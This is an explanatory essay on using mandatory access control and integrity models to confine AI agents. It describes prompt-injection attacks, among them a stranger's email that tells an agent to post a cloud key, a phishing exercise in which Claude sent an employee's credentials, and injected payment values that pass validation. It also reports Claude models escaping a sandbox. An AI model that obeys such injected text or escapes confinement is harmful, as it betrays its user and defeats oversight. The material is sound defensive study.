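# Mandatory access control and integrity models as a template for confining AI agents

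## Agents with a user's authority, and what mandatory access control is

Mandatory access control (MAC) is a family of operating-system mechanisms that limit what programs can do. An administrator or other policy authority sets the rules, the operating system enforces them on every program, and neither the program nor the user running it can override them. The idea dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted to keep documents at several levels of secrecy on one computer used by people with different clearances. Linux servers, Windows machines and Android phones now run versions of it. Security researchers have recently turned to MAC for AI agents, which act on a user's computer and accounts with little supervision. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji and Wu, 2026), for example, proposes a MAC framework meant to keep an agent from using its tools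 for more than the user's task requires.

### How an agent works

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop on a user's behalf. The software around the model, called the runtime, puts the user's task and descriptions of the available tools in the model's context, which is the text the model takes in before it produces its next output. The model then outputs either an answer or a request to call a tool, for example to search the mailbox, open a file or run a command. The runtime carries out each call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again, until the model outputs an answer.

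Even small requests take several turns. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who wants an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarize them and save the summary. This requires a mail search, some retrieval and a write to disk, in a sequence that nobody programmed in advance. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one of the main differences from ordinary software is that the model chooses the steps as it goes, influenced by whatever is in its context at the time.

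For example, a software developer might run such an agent on her laptop. The agent reads her mail and the web, edits the files in a project folder, and runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) to build and test the project. It has credentials for her mail account, her code-hosting site and her company's cloud servers. On Monday she asks it to read the weekend's mail about a failing build, fix the fault and push the corrected code to the hosting site.

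That job needs some mail, one folder and one credential, but by default the agent has access to far more. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a source-code audit, found that locally installed agents run with the full privileges of the user who launches them. The developer's agent can therefore open her tax returns and saved passwords. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning rights that a program holds merely because of whose account it runs in. The runtime has no internal boundary either. The component that parses the model's output has the same rights as the component that runs shell commands, so a missing check in one of them can let a stranger's text directly trigger an action on the machine. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published security advisories about the source code of a single agent, OpenClaw.

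Suppose one of the weekend's emails comes from a stranger. It mentions the failing build, then tells any assistant processing the message to read the cloud key and post it to a web address "for verification". This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content an agent reads as if they came from its user. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a similarly mundane real example, an email about "restructuring materials" that told the recipient's assistant it had full authorization to submit an employee's name and address to an outside system. The attack worked half the time against ChatGPT when the user had asked for research on the day's emails.

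The weakness arises because the user's request, the developer's instructions and the stranger's email all reach the model as one stream of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Markers in the stream show where the user's turn begins, but Bhattarai and Vu (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that the markers are tokens too, and an attacker can write or imitate them. Nor can a developer train the model to ignore every outside instruction, because an agent learns how to use a tool by reading the tool's documentation, which is outside text that changes its behavior.

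### The Trojan horse

Most computers protect files with discretionary access control (DAC), in which the owner of a file decides who else may use it. Ordinary Unix permissions work this way. The developer can set the permissions on her cloud key so that only her account can read it, and she probably has.

Security researchers knew by the 1970s why this is not enough. Jordan (1987), in *A Guide to Understanding Discretionary Access Control in Trusted Systems*, a manual from the US National Computer Security Center, explains the problem with two users, DOE and DRAKE. DOE owns a sensitive file and has set its permissions so that nobody else can read it. DRAKE creates a file that DOE's programs can write to and DRAKE's can read, then writes a useful utility with a hidden function that copies DOE's file into it. DRAKE recommends the utility to DOE. When DOE runs it, the utility takes on DOE's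 identity, reads the sensitive file and writes the copy. The permissions that the two users set allow every one of these accesses. A program like DRAKE's, which uses the rights of the person running it to serve someone else, is called a Trojan horse.

The developer's agent fits the same pattern, except that the stranger only had to send an email, whereas DRAKE had to write a program and talk DOE into running it. An email was enough because the agent, though an honest program, takes on new instructions as it reads. This makes it a confused deputy, a program with legitimate rights that a less privileged party induces to misuse them. The operating system grants the agent's request for the key because the process runs in the developer's account, which may read that file. A stricter permission on the key would not help, since any setting that shuts out the agent also shuts out the developer, and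 a program running as the owner can loosen the permission again.

Giving the agent its own account would be a real improvement. Jordan makes the related point that a Trojan horse does less harm when each process can reach only the objects it needs. But the agent must still be able to read the user's mail and use at least one credential, and under discretionary control anyone who may read information may also pass it on. Stanford University lecture slides illustrate this with a one-line command that mails a private file to an enemy address, which no permission bit prevents.

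The argument applies whatever the reason a program misbehaves. *The Inevitability of Failure* (Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues, 1998), a paper from the US National Security Agency, treats flawed and malicious software alike because either can use the user's rights in ways the user never intended. It also warns that the line between data and code was vanishing, so that merely importing data could bring in hostile code, as with the stranger's email. An agent can go wrong in further ways. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, lists misuse by the user, attack from outside, and model misbehavior, meaning harmful action that no one asked for. As examples of model misbehavior, it reports that Claude models escaped a sandbox (an environment in which the operating system limits what a program can reach) to finish a task. An agent that misreads the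 developer's request and deletes the wrong directory, or one that has picked up aims of its own in training, makes the same system calls under the same account as one that a stranger has hijacked, so discretionary control allows the calls in all three cases.

### What makes a control mandatory

Jordan then repeats the example with a mandatory policy in place. DOE and his file are now at a sensitive level, and DRAKE and his file are at a non-sensitive level. DOE runs the utility, which takes on his identity and level and reads the sensitive file as before. When it tries to write to DRAKE's file, the system blocks the write because a process at the sensitive level may not write to a non-sensitive object. Neither DRAKE nor DOE can grant an exception. The drawback is that the rule also binds DOE when he has a good reason to share something.

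Secrecy levels are only one kind of mandatory policy. Loscocco and colleagues call any policy mandatory if an administrator tightly controls both its logic and the assignment of security attributes to programs and files. They argue that keeping the user and administrator roles separate helps even when one person holds both, as is often the case on a laptop. The developer can write a policy in her administrator role, and an agent running in her everyday role cannot change it, whatever instructions the email contains.

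### The reference monitor

Some component has to do the refusing. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reporting for the panel that the Air Force had convened, called it the reference monitor. It stands between subjects (the active parties, such as users and programs) and objects (files, devices, other programs), and checks each access against a table of authorized ones. The table has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell lists the permitted operations. Anderson set three requirements:

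- **Tamperproof.** If a program can alter the checker, the check is worth nothing.
- **Always invoked.** If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security machinery and must meet the same standards as the rest of it.
- **Verifiable.** The mechanism must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

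The panel checked the Honeywell 635, a commercial system of its day, against this list. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check while it worked on the program's behalf. The operating system as a whole could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Penetration teams had already broken it several times.

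An AI model does no better in this role. A monitor that refuses 99% of forbidden requests leaves 1% for an attacker to search for, as Christodorescu and colleagues observe, and nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy. A permission check written into the agent's runtime is at least ordinary code, but it runs with the same rights as everything else in the runtime, so an agent that can run shell commands may be able to edit the check's settings. Zhang and colleagues also describe how such a check can run too late, after the action it should have prevented.

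A sound monitor can also enforce a table that fails to prevent theft. If the rows list only users, DRAKE's utility gets DOE's rights and the monitor allows the theft. Anderson's definition allows rights to depend on the program's function as well as on the user. The agent on the developer's laptop therefore needs its own row, with fewer entries than hers.

### Labels and what may flow where

A table with a cell for every program and every file would be enormous, so mandatory systems usually attach labels to both and state the rules in terms of the labels. In the classical military scheme a label is a pair (*c*, *s*), where *c* is a level such as secret and *s* is a set of categories such as {Nuclear, Crypto}. One label dominates another when its level is at least as high and its set contains all of the other's categories:

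(*c*₁, *s*₁) dominates (*c*₂, *s*₂) if and only if *c*₁ ≥ *c*₂ and *s*₁ ⊇ *s*₂.

Dominance is a partial order, so some pairs of labels have no ranking. For example, (Secret, {Nuclear}) and (Secret, {Crypto}) share a level, but neither label dominates the other because neither set contains the other.

The Bell–LaPadula model of 1973 uses this order to protect confidentiality. A subject may read an object only if the subject's label dominates the object's ("no read up"), and may write to an object only if the object's label dominates the subject's ("no write down"). Secrets can then move up the order but never down, which is the rule that stopped DRAKE. The model doesn't protect against corruption, however. According to course notes from Rutgers University, it lets a user with a low clearance write garbage into a top-secret file. Kenneth Biba's model of the mid-1970s protects integrity instead,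 by reversing the two rules. Integrity labels rank how far something can be trusted not to be under an adversary's control. The developer needs confidentiality rules to govern whether her cloud key can leave the laptop, and integrity rules to govern whether a stranger's email can steer a shell command.

Labels are powerful because their order is transitive. The notation *A* ⊑ *B* means that information may flow from *A* to *B*. Suppose the policy forbids any flow from the key to the internet. If the agent has read the key, then key ⊑ agent. If agent ⊑ internet also held, transitivity would give key ⊑ internet, which the policy forbids. So an agent that has read the key cannot write to the internet, and proving this doesn't require examining the agent's code.

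The alternative is to close leaks one by one, and the Stanford University slides show how this fails for an antivirus scanner that must read all of a user's files. If the scanner can't use the network, it can pass the data to the program that downloads updates. If that route is closed, it can leave a file in a shared folder or encode the data in a pattern of locks on the virus database. The developer's agent has an easier route, since it can paste the key into a project file and let the next push carry it to the hosting site. Under a label rule, the file written after the agent read the key would carry the key's label, and the push would fail. Covert channels, which are signals as indirect as the lock pattern, can get past label systems too, though Loscocco and colleagues argue that forcing an attacker to resort to them is already a gain.

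### How much to leave to the model

People who build and study agents disagree about how much to rely on boundaries of this sort. Bhattarai and Vu, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, take the strict view that security requires deterministic enforcement outside the model. They support this view with a theorem that if a system separates commands from data by content alone, some attacker's text will get through with non-zero probability. The proof sketch is little more than the observation that attacker and classifier work in the same medium. It establishes that training alone cannot give a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed. In Bhattarai and Vu's own design, the model only proposes actions from a fixed list, and a conventional program allows or denies each one. They acknowledge that an agent with permission to send email could still send a harmful one under this design.

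The other view is that training and classifiers already provide much of the protection against prompt injection, and must. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully "solved". According to The Decoder, OpenAI calls deterministic guarantees "challenging" and relies on finding new attacks and countering them quickly. OpenAI says most attempts to make ChatGPT send private information to a third party fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. Anthropic reports that injection attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on one benchmark about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after a hundred adaptive attempts.

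The argument for relying on the model is mainly about usefulness. An agent sealed in a temporary container can do little damage, but it also can't change the files its user wants changed. Tight rules are also hard to write when the job keeps changing. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in a project tracker. A good policy would let the agent open that issue, write in the comment box and do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change when the context already contains text from strangers. Wiping the context would be safe, but it would discard the work so far.

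Neither company argues for only one kind of defense. OpenAI recommends designing systems so that a successful manipulation does limited harm, and Anthropic recommends putting hard limits in the environment and relying on the model layer where those limits are missing. Anthropic's best evidence for hard limits is an internal exercise from February 2026, in which a researcher phished an employee into pasting a prompt that told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defenses had nothing suspicious to detect, and Anthropic concluded that only blocking network traffic or access to the credentials folder would have stopped the attack.

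The strict view looks right for the developer's cloud key, because the agent never needs it to fix the build, so a rule that keeps the agent away from it wouldn't interfere with her work on Monday. Her mail is harder to restrict, because the agent has to read it to do the job, and the stranger's message is in the same inbox.

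## Biba's integrity rules and the low-water mark

The developer's agent has to read text that strangers can write, and it has to change files that she relies on. Biba studied this problem at the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor to the US Air Force, while MITRE was designing a secure version of the Multics operating system. Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (revised edition, 1977) distinguishes two ways of corrupting a program from outside. The attacker can write to the program's files, which is a direct attack, or supply data or code that the program later uses, which is an indirect attack. Biba compared the first to an assault with a knife and the second to poisoning someone's food. Prompt injection is an indirect attack because the stranger never touches the project and the agent does the damage.

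Secrecy labels alone cannot protect integrity. Biba's example was a database of interstate transport routes. Many programs need to read it, so it can't be secret, but emergency logistics depend on it, so hardly anyone should be able to change it. A single label cannot express both requirements. Biba therefore gave every subject and object a second label, its integrity level *i*. An object's level depends on how much harm sabotage of it could do.

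### Strict integrity

Biba's recommended policy has three rules, which cover observing (reading), modifying, and invoking (calling on another program to act). Running a program file counts as observing it, because the process takes its instructions from the file.

- *s* may observe *o* only if *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*).
- *s* may modify *o* only if *i*(*o*) ≤ *i*(*s*).
- *s* may invoke *s*₂ only if *i*(*s*₂) ≤ *i*(*s*).

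Under the first rule, a subject can't read anything less trustworthy than itself, and under the second, it can't modify anything more trustworthy. The third rule, that it can't call a more trustworthy program, follows from the second because a call changes what the called program does next. A hijacked low-integrity agent therefore can't call a high-integrity deployment program and turn it into a confused deputy.

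Biba treated a call that waits for an answer as two invocations, one in each direction, and the third rule permits both only when the caller and the program it calls have the same integrity level. Most of an agent's tool calls wait for an answer, so under strict integrity a tool that runs as a separate program and returns a result has to run at the agent's own level.

In exchange, the policy guarantees that no chain of reads and writes can carry information upward. Suppose information passes from object *o*₁ to *o*₂ and onward, with subject *s*ₖ reading *o*ₖ and then writing *o*ₖ₊₁. The first two rules give, for every link,

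*i*(*o*ₖ₊₁) ≤ *i*(*s*ₖ) ≤ *i*(*o*ₖ).

Because ≤ is transitive, the last object in the chain can't have a higher integrity level than the first. As with secrecy labels, the proof holds no matter what the subjects compute.

### The low-water mark and the ring policy

Biba also described a policy that lets a subject read anything but lowers its level to match. After each read,

*i*(*s*) := min(*i*(*s*), *i*(*o*)).

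The rules on modifying and invoking stay the same. The policy is called the low-water mark because the subject's level records the lowest thing it has read so far. The guarantee also stays the same, because after a read the subject ranks no higher than what it read, and neither does anything it writes afterwards. Strict integrity blocks the dangerous read, while the low-water mark allows it and blocks later writes to anything ranked above the subject's new level.

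The ring policy, named after the protection rings in the Multics hardware, keeps integrity levels fixed and doesn't restrict reading. A low subject can't write to a high object, so direct attacks fail. But a high subject may read untrusted text and then write whatever that text leads it to write. Biba left each program to check what it reads. Windows uses a similar policy, since its integrity levels restrict writing by default but mostly don't restrict reading files.

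### The five steps

Suppose the developer's agent, while fixing the build, looks up the error message on a web page and then mails a colleague that the fault is gone. Let level 3 be the developer's instructions. Level 2 covers the project files and her outgoing mail, since colleagues act on what she sends. Level 1 is anything a stranger can write, including web pages and incoming mail from outside. Under strict integrity and the ring policy, someone must choose a fixed level for the agent in advance, and 2 is the natural choice. Under the low-water mark, the agent can start at 3.

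| Step (level of the object) | Strict integrity | Low-water mark | Ring policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the user's request (3) | Allowed | Allowed, agent stays at 3 | Allowed |
| 2. Read a project file (2) | Allowed | Allowed, agent drops to 2 | Allowed |
| 3. Read a web page (1) | **Blocked** | Allowed, agent drops to 1 | Allowed |
| 4. Write to the project (2) | Allowed | **Blocked** | Allowed |
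| 5. Send mail (2) | Allowed | **Blocked** | Allowed |

Under strict integrity, the agent can finish if it can do so without reading the page. On Monday it can't finish, because the developer has asked it to read the weekend's mail, and the stranger's email is also at level 1. No other fixed level helps. At level 3 the agent couldn't read the project file, and at level 1 it could read everything but couldn't save the fix or send the mail.

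Under the low-water mark policy, the agent can read a web page to learn what is wrong with the build, but it then cannot save the repair. An agent that wrote first and browsed afterwards could save its work, but agents usually read to decide what to write. The ring policy blocks neither the reading nor the writing, so the agent can save the repair, but it can also act on any instructions it picked up from the web page.

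Biba wrote that the low-water mark "has rather disagreeable behavior". A program can lose access to files it needs by reading low-integrity data, and it must be restarted to recover. For an agent, restarting means wiping the context. The problem grows with the length of the session because the integrity level can only fall, so reading one low-integrity page restricts everything the agent does afterward. Security researchers call this drift "label creep".

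One variant lowers the object's level instead. If an agent at level 1 writes to a project file, the file drops to level 1. Biba rejected this as a protection because it only makes the corruption visible, and every file may eventually drop to the lowest level. Biba thought a related scheme could serve as an audit tool among people who broadly trust each other. It would keep a separate "corruption level" for each file and block nothing. The developer could use it on Monday to see which files her agent changed after reading a stranger's text, and review those before the push.

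Biba recommended strict integrity as the strongest practicable protection and the easiest to understand, with the ring policy as a fallback where the strict rules proved too cumbersome. The MITRE report was too optimistic in claiming that programming difficulty often disappears once people know the rules. According to UC Riverside's lecture slides *Integrity* (2025), nobody has achieved this kind of integrity in practice, because too many programs have to provide high-integrity services to others.

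### LOMAC and self-revocation

The best-known attempt to use the low-water mark on ordinary computers is LOMAC, a Linux kernel module that Timothy Fraser first described in 2000. In a mailing-list post, *LWM (Was RFC: Requirements...)* (2000), Fraser put compatibility ahead of quality of protection, the reverse of Biba's priorities, and conceded that the model might leave a system relying on trusted programs.

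*LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) reduced the levels to two. System programs, libraries and configuration files are high, while network programs, users' files and downloads are low. A list of 25 rules assigns every file a level by its location, so nobody has to label files one at a time. For example, everything under the root directory is high except users' home directories, which are low apart from the web server's directory among them. A process that reads a low file drops to low and never rises. Low processes may still write to terminals and serial lines, which are formally high, because otherwise they could not show the user anything.

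Even so, early versions broke everyday commands. Fraser typed `ps auxw | less`, which sends a list of running programs through a pipe to a viewer, and got a blank screen. The first program had read low-integrity system information, so its own level dropped to low. The pipe was still at high integrity, so the kernel refused the write and the viewer received nothing. Fraser named this the self-revocation problem because the program's own read had removed its write access.

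The remedy was to treat all the processes in one command line, or job, as a single subject. When one process drops to a lower integrity level, they all do, and LOMAC does not check the pipes between them. This required another rule to stop unrelated programs from passing data through an unchecked pipe. Under Fraser's rule, reproduced in the UC Riverside slides, a pipe belongs to whichever job first reads or writes it. A stricter rule, allowing only one job to hold a given pipe, would have broken the C shell, a common command interpreter that creates pipes for other jobs. In trials, Fraser's rule worked for commands typed at a shell but caused trouble with some scheduled background jobs.

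A process can also keep access that it should have lost. If it maps a file into its memory, it can change the file without further system calls, so the kernel does not check those changes. The 2001 version of LOMAC did not fix this. FreeBSD, another Unix-like system, later adopted the policy, and Debian's *MAC_LOMAC(4)*, a copy of the FreeBSD manual page, lists settings that revoke such mappings when a process's integrity level drops.

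*Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, from Stony Brook University's Secure Systems Lab, describes a Linux module that moves the refusal earlier. If opening a low-integrity file would later make a process lose access it already holds, the module refuses to open the file. Most programs can cope with a file that won't open, but few can cope with a write that fails halfway. An agent would benefit less, because it tends to open a file, write to it and close it within one tool call, so it has nothing open when it fetches the web page. The module would let the agent's integrity level drop, and the next attempt to open the project file for writing would fail.

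LOMAC was tolerable partly because of where Fraser drew the line between high and low integrity. The developer's project sits in her home directory, which is low, along with her cloud key and tax returns. Her agent also starts low, so it can write to all of them, whatever it has read. LOMAC would stop a hijacked agent from replacing system programs, even if the agent had administrator rights, but it would not protect the files she cares about.

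### Exceptions for ordinary programs

*Usable Mandatory Integrity Protection for Operating Systems* (Li, Mao and Chen, 2007) describes UMIP, a system that gives each process a one-bit integrity level, high or low. A high process becomes low when it receives network traffic, reads a contaminated file or takes data from a low process. A low process can't load code into the kernel, change firewall rules or write to any file that isn't world-writable under the existing Unix permissions. Because UMIP uses those permissions, it protects users' files as well as the system's, and administrators don't have to label them.

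Li and colleagues chose this design because a program's identity is little help in determining who is behind a request. The Linux command `insmod`, for example, loads code into the kernel. If an administrator at the keyboard runs it, the kernel should allow the request. If a file-transfer server runs it, an attacker has almost certainly taken over the server. The user account and the program are the same in both cases, so the only useful evidence is the chain of processes that led to the request and what they had been exposed to. An agent's `git push` is similar, since it might result from the developer's request or from a stranger's email.

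UMIP also splits Biba's single label for files into two, one for importance and one for contamination. System logs are contaminated, because programs that talk to the network write to them, but an intruder must not be able to alter them. With one label, marking the logs as contaminated would let every low-integrity process write to them. UMIP reads a file's importance from its permissions and records contamination in a disused permission bit. The developer's inbox also needs both labels, because it holds text from strangers but she would not want an agent to rewrite it.

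Without exceptions, the basic rule would have stopped most servers from working. Li and colleagues therefore let an administrator specify that a program keeps its integrity level even when it receives network traffic (the remote-login server, the software updater), receives data from low-integrity processes (the graphical display server), or reads low-integrity files (the text editor). Other programs drop to a lower level but keep access to specific files. The mail server, for instance, may still write to its queues. The sample policy for a working server names 17 programs.

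The group ran this server for its own use for several months. To test it, they gave a simulated attacker a remote command shell with full administrator rights. The attacker tried to install two rootkits (software that hides an intruder's presence), mail out the password file, and alter a user's web pages. All the attempts failed with UMIP running, whereas without it the attacker installed both rootkits and mailed out the password file. UMIP slowed a standard benchmark by about 3% overall, though the shortest read and write operations took 16–18% longer.

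These results are good for the threat that Li and colleagues had in mind, but the attacks all ended in something that a low-integrity process should not do. Someone attacking an agent wants the agent to do things that are part of its job. UMIP would also lower the level of an agent that uses a hosted model as soon as the model's first reply arrived over the network. The agent could then no longer write to the project, even though it had not yet read any email. The developer would need an exception. UMIP allows one for a user's entire home directory, which protects the operating system but not her files. Alternatively, she could declare that the agent keeps its level despite network traffic, as the remote-login server does. That amounts to applying the ring policy to web pages and relying on the model to resist what it reads. Li and colleagues admit that UMIP assumes such programs can be trusted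 and does nothing to justify that trust. Trusting a text editor this way is fairly safe, because it displays a stranger's text without acting on it.

A desktop system has hundreds of thousands of objects that need integrity labels, according to Sun, Sekar and colleagues (2008) in *Practical proactive integrity preservation*. They blame the slow uptake of integrity models partly on this number and partly on broken applications. They separated the labels from the access policies, so a file's low label does not by itself determine what a program may do with it. An automated analysis generates most of the labels and policies, and they report that applications stay usable in most cases. Secure Systems Lab's *Portable Integrity Protection System (PIP)* describes a later design from Stony Brook that confines trusted programs as well as untrusted ones. Because this protects the trusted programs,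 the untrusted ones need only a few restrictions and mostly run as normal.

### What the rules leave out

None of Biba's policies protects secrets. Under the low-water mark, the agent drops to level 1 when it reads the stranger's email. It may still read the cloud key, because it may read anything, and post the key to the stranger's web address, because that address is also at level 1. The policy therefore allows the theft, even though it stops the agent from saving the repair. Strict integrity prevents this theft only by stopping the agent from reading the email. If the malicious text comes from the user, as when Anthropic's researcher phished an employee into pasting a prompt, the agent at level 2 may read a key at level 3 and write to an address at level 1 without breaking a rule. UMIP hides some files from low processes, but only those that belong to system accounts, so it does not hide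 the developer's key.

Biba expected integrity rules to run alongside the Bell–LaPadula secrecy rules, and showed that secrecy and integrity labels combine into a single partial order, so one verification method covers both. Under the combined rules, a subject can have read and write access only to objects whose secrecy and integrity labels both match its own, and some users may be unable to reach parts of the file system.

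The rules also do not check whether a high-integrity program is sound. Biba assumed that some outside authority had already done so, and warned that a mandatory policy has little effect on accidents. An agent that has read only the developer's request can misunderstand it and delete the wrong directory without breaking any rule. An agent that picked up aims of its own in training can also obey every rule, because its level depends on the trust someone placed in it beforehand and what it has read since it started.

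Finally, none of the three policies provides a way to raise a label. Under strict integrity or the low-water mark, the proof that bad information can't move up applies equally to good information, so a correct fix on a web page can never reach the project file. Administrators need such upward flows whenever they install an update. UMIP allows them through a utility that clears a file's contamination mark, but any high-integrity process can run it on contents that haven't passed a check. Endorsement would be sounder, because a program that people have examined for the purpose would test the data before raising its label, but Biba's model doesn't provide for such a program.

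## The Clark–Wilson model and certified procedures

Biba's model has no procedure for endorsing untrusted data. In 1987 David Clark, of MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, published a model built around such procedures. Their paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, argued that businesses had long protected their records through two accounting practices, without ranking people or files by level.

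One practice is the well-formed transaction, which lets staff change the records only in set ways that keep them consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a clerk enters every payment in two accounts, and changing only one of them leaves the books out of balance. The other practice is separation of duty, which splits a job so that nobody can complete a fraud alone. One employee orders goods, another records their delivery and a third authorizes payment. A clerk who invents an order then needs a colleague to record a false delivery.

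Integrity levels express neither practice. Under Biba's rules, a clerk who ranks high enough to write to the ledger may write anything in it. Clark and Wilson's paper proposing an alternative quickly led to a three-day workshop in October 1987. Four bodies sponsored it, including the center that issued Jordan's manual, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

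### Procedures in place of levels

The model has four parts:

- A **constrained data item** is data whose integrity the system must protect, such as a ledger.
- An **unconstrained data item** is any other data, including whatever a user types or a stranger emails.
- A **transformation procedure** is a program that people have certified to take constrained data from one valid state to another.
- An **integrity verification procedure** checks that the constrained data are valid when it runs, for example that the books balance and match the bank statement.

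The guarantee works by induction. Let *V*(*x*) mean that the data are valid in state *x*. A verification procedure establishes *V*(*x*₀) at the start, and certification establishes for each transformation procedure *T* that

*V*(*x*) ⇒ *V*(*T*(*x*)).

If nothing except these procedures can change the data, every later state is valid too.

To enforce this, the system keeps a list of triples (user, procedure, data). A user may run a procedure on data only if the list contains that triple. Including the user in each triple allows separation of duty, because the list can assign ordering to one person and payment to another. The system must also authenticate users, and each procedure must write to an append-only log. Only the person who certifies a procedure may change its entries in the list, and that person may not run it.

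An operating system or database can enforce the triples mechanically, but people have to certify the procedures, and the whole guarantee depends on that certification.

### Turning untrusted input into valid data

Some procedures must accept unconstrained data, since every order and payment starts as something a person typed. Clark and Wilson required such a procedure to either convert every possible input into valid constrained data or reject it and change nothing. Their typical example was a data-entry program that checks what a clerk types.

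This is endorsement, since the procedure reads low-integrity data, checks them, and then writes high-integrity data. In UMIP, the listed programs are assumed to deserve such trust, but Clark and Wilson's rule requires someone to show that they do.

The rule is demanding because "every possible input" includes inputs that an attacker has designed. A certifier can meet it for a date or an amount, where a short test separates valid values from invalid ones, but no such test exists for a paragraph of English that a language model will read.

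### CW-Lite

Certification proved too expensive even for ordinary software. Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer (2006), in *Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications*, observed that most widely used systems had no verification of this kind at all. They proposed a weaker property, CW-Lite, which drops the proof that programs are correct and keeps the control over what flows into them. If a program *s* receives data from a program *s*ᵢ through an input *I*, then

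flow(*s*ᵢ, *s*, *I*) ∧ ¬filter(*s*, *I*) ⇒ int(*s*ᵢ) ≥ int(*s*).

In words, any input that the program does not filter must come from a source at least as trustworthy as the program itself.

Shankar and colleagues implemented this in SELinux, a mandatory access control module for Linux, by giving each program two sets of permissions. The default set allows input only from trusted sources. A developer marks each line of code that opens an untrusted input with the annotation `DO_FILTER`, and only those lines get the wider set, which also allows untrusted input. An analysis tool then searches the policy for any flow from an untrusted program into an unmarked input.

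The researchers tested their tool on OpenSSH, the standard remote-login server, and on a file-transfer server, using the policies that shipped with Fedora Linux. The tool found many unnecessary flows. For instance, 200 untrusted program types could write to a terminal device that OpenSSH's privileged parts were allowed to read but never needed to. Policy writers had often used shorthand that granted many permissions at once.

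Apart from log files, OpenSSH needed untrusted data at only three inputs: new connections, commands from its own unprivileged network process, and the terminal of the user's shell. The privileged code passes along data from the connections and the terminal without interpreting it, so those two inputs needed little filtering. Only the commands from the network process required serious work.

An agent has no such easy inputs, because the model interprets everything in its context. CW-Lite also checks only that a filter exists, not that it works. The developer could mark her agent's mail reader with `DO_FILTER` and satisfy the property without being any safer from the stranger's email.

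### One payment

The system can instead check the actions an agent requests, treating all of the agent's output as unconstrained data. The agent cannot write directly to the company's payment ledger or to the production branch (the version of the code that customers use). It can only call procedures that validate typed fields.

Suppose that on Tuesday the developer asks her agent to pay a hosting company's invoice, which arrived by mail. The agent, or a separate model with no tools, extracts the fields and calls `post_payment` with supplier 1042, invoice 7731, $2,400 and a short memo. The procedure checks that:

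1. the supplier is on the approved list, which also supplies the bank account;
2. the invoice is unpaid and belongs to an open order from that supplier;
3. the amount is positive and no more than the unpaid part of the order, here $4,800;
4. the memo is plain text of at most 80 characters, and the call has no other fields.

If every check passes, the procedure makes the two ledger entries and logs the call. Otherwise, it leaves the ledger unchanged. An attacker who controls the email's text, and through it the agent, could try the following.

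| Injected value | Result |
|---|---|
| A new bank account for supplier 1042 | Stopped, because the call has no such field |
| An amount of $48,000 | Stopped, because it exceeds the order |
| A database command after the invoice number | Stopped, because no invoice matches |
| An extra field reading "approved: yes" | Stopped, because the field is unknown |
| $4,800, when only half the service has arrived | **Passes** |
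| Supplier 2210 and one of its own unpaid invoices | **Passes** |
| A memo reading "Pay all of 2210's invoices today" | **Passes** |

The values that pass are well formed but wrong. The ledger still balances after each one and matches the bank statement, so a verification procedure doesn't detect the error either. *CONTINUITY* (2026), which proposes a way to carry security facts between an agent's controls, acknowledges the same limit, that a trusted validator can reach an incorrect conclusion and the system will still enforce it. The memo does no harm in the ledger, but it becomes a prompt injection if another agent later reads the entry and treats it as trusted.

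Separation of duty stops the $4,800 payment. If a colleague records deliveries in a file that the agent can't write to, `post_payment` can limit the amount to the value of the goods delivered. The payment to supplier 2210 is harder to catch, because the company owes that money and only the developer's request shows that it is the wrong bill.

Splitting work between two agents does not necessarily separate their duties. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) compares two designs for an agent that transfers money, each with the same number of components. In one, a single party controls the agent, the policy service, the ledger interface and the credentials, so that party can make the transfer alone. In the other, a different party controls the final check and the posting of the transfer. If the developer's agent and a reviewing agent both run in her account, the arrangement resembles the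 first design. If both agents read the stranger's email, one message may hijack both.

Several recent designs apply separation of duty to endorsement. *ContextNest* (2026) manages the documents that agents may read, and in its governed mode nobody can approve a document they wrote. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) requires at least two independent parties to agree before an agent's stored memory gains trust. Parties count as independent only if they use separate authenticated channels or belong to separate administrative domains. *PerMIT* (2026) makes the user the endorser and treats a confirmation as approval of one value for one tool.

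### Authority for one action

A triple is a standing permission, so if the list contains (developer's agent, `post_payment`, ledger), the agent may post payments even on Monday, when the developer asked only for a build fix. The stranger's email could then trigger a payment that passes every check.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, describes a system, CXI, that grants permission for one action at a time. It assumes that attackers can influence what the model proposes, and puts a gate in front of every tool that has side effects. The gate writes the proposed action in a standard form, called the manifest, and requires three kinds of authority for it:

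- **Field authority.** Each field that directs the action must get its value from a trusted source or from a typed release, which is a value from untrusted text that trusted code has checked for that one field. A file path taken from an error log may fill the path field, but it can't choose the tool.
- **Effect authority.** A patch or database command can do things its text does not make obvious, so trusted code works out the exact change it would make to the current system, and a validator must authorize that change.
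- **Invocation authority.** The call needs a single-use permission to happen at all, which also covers retries and repeated calls.

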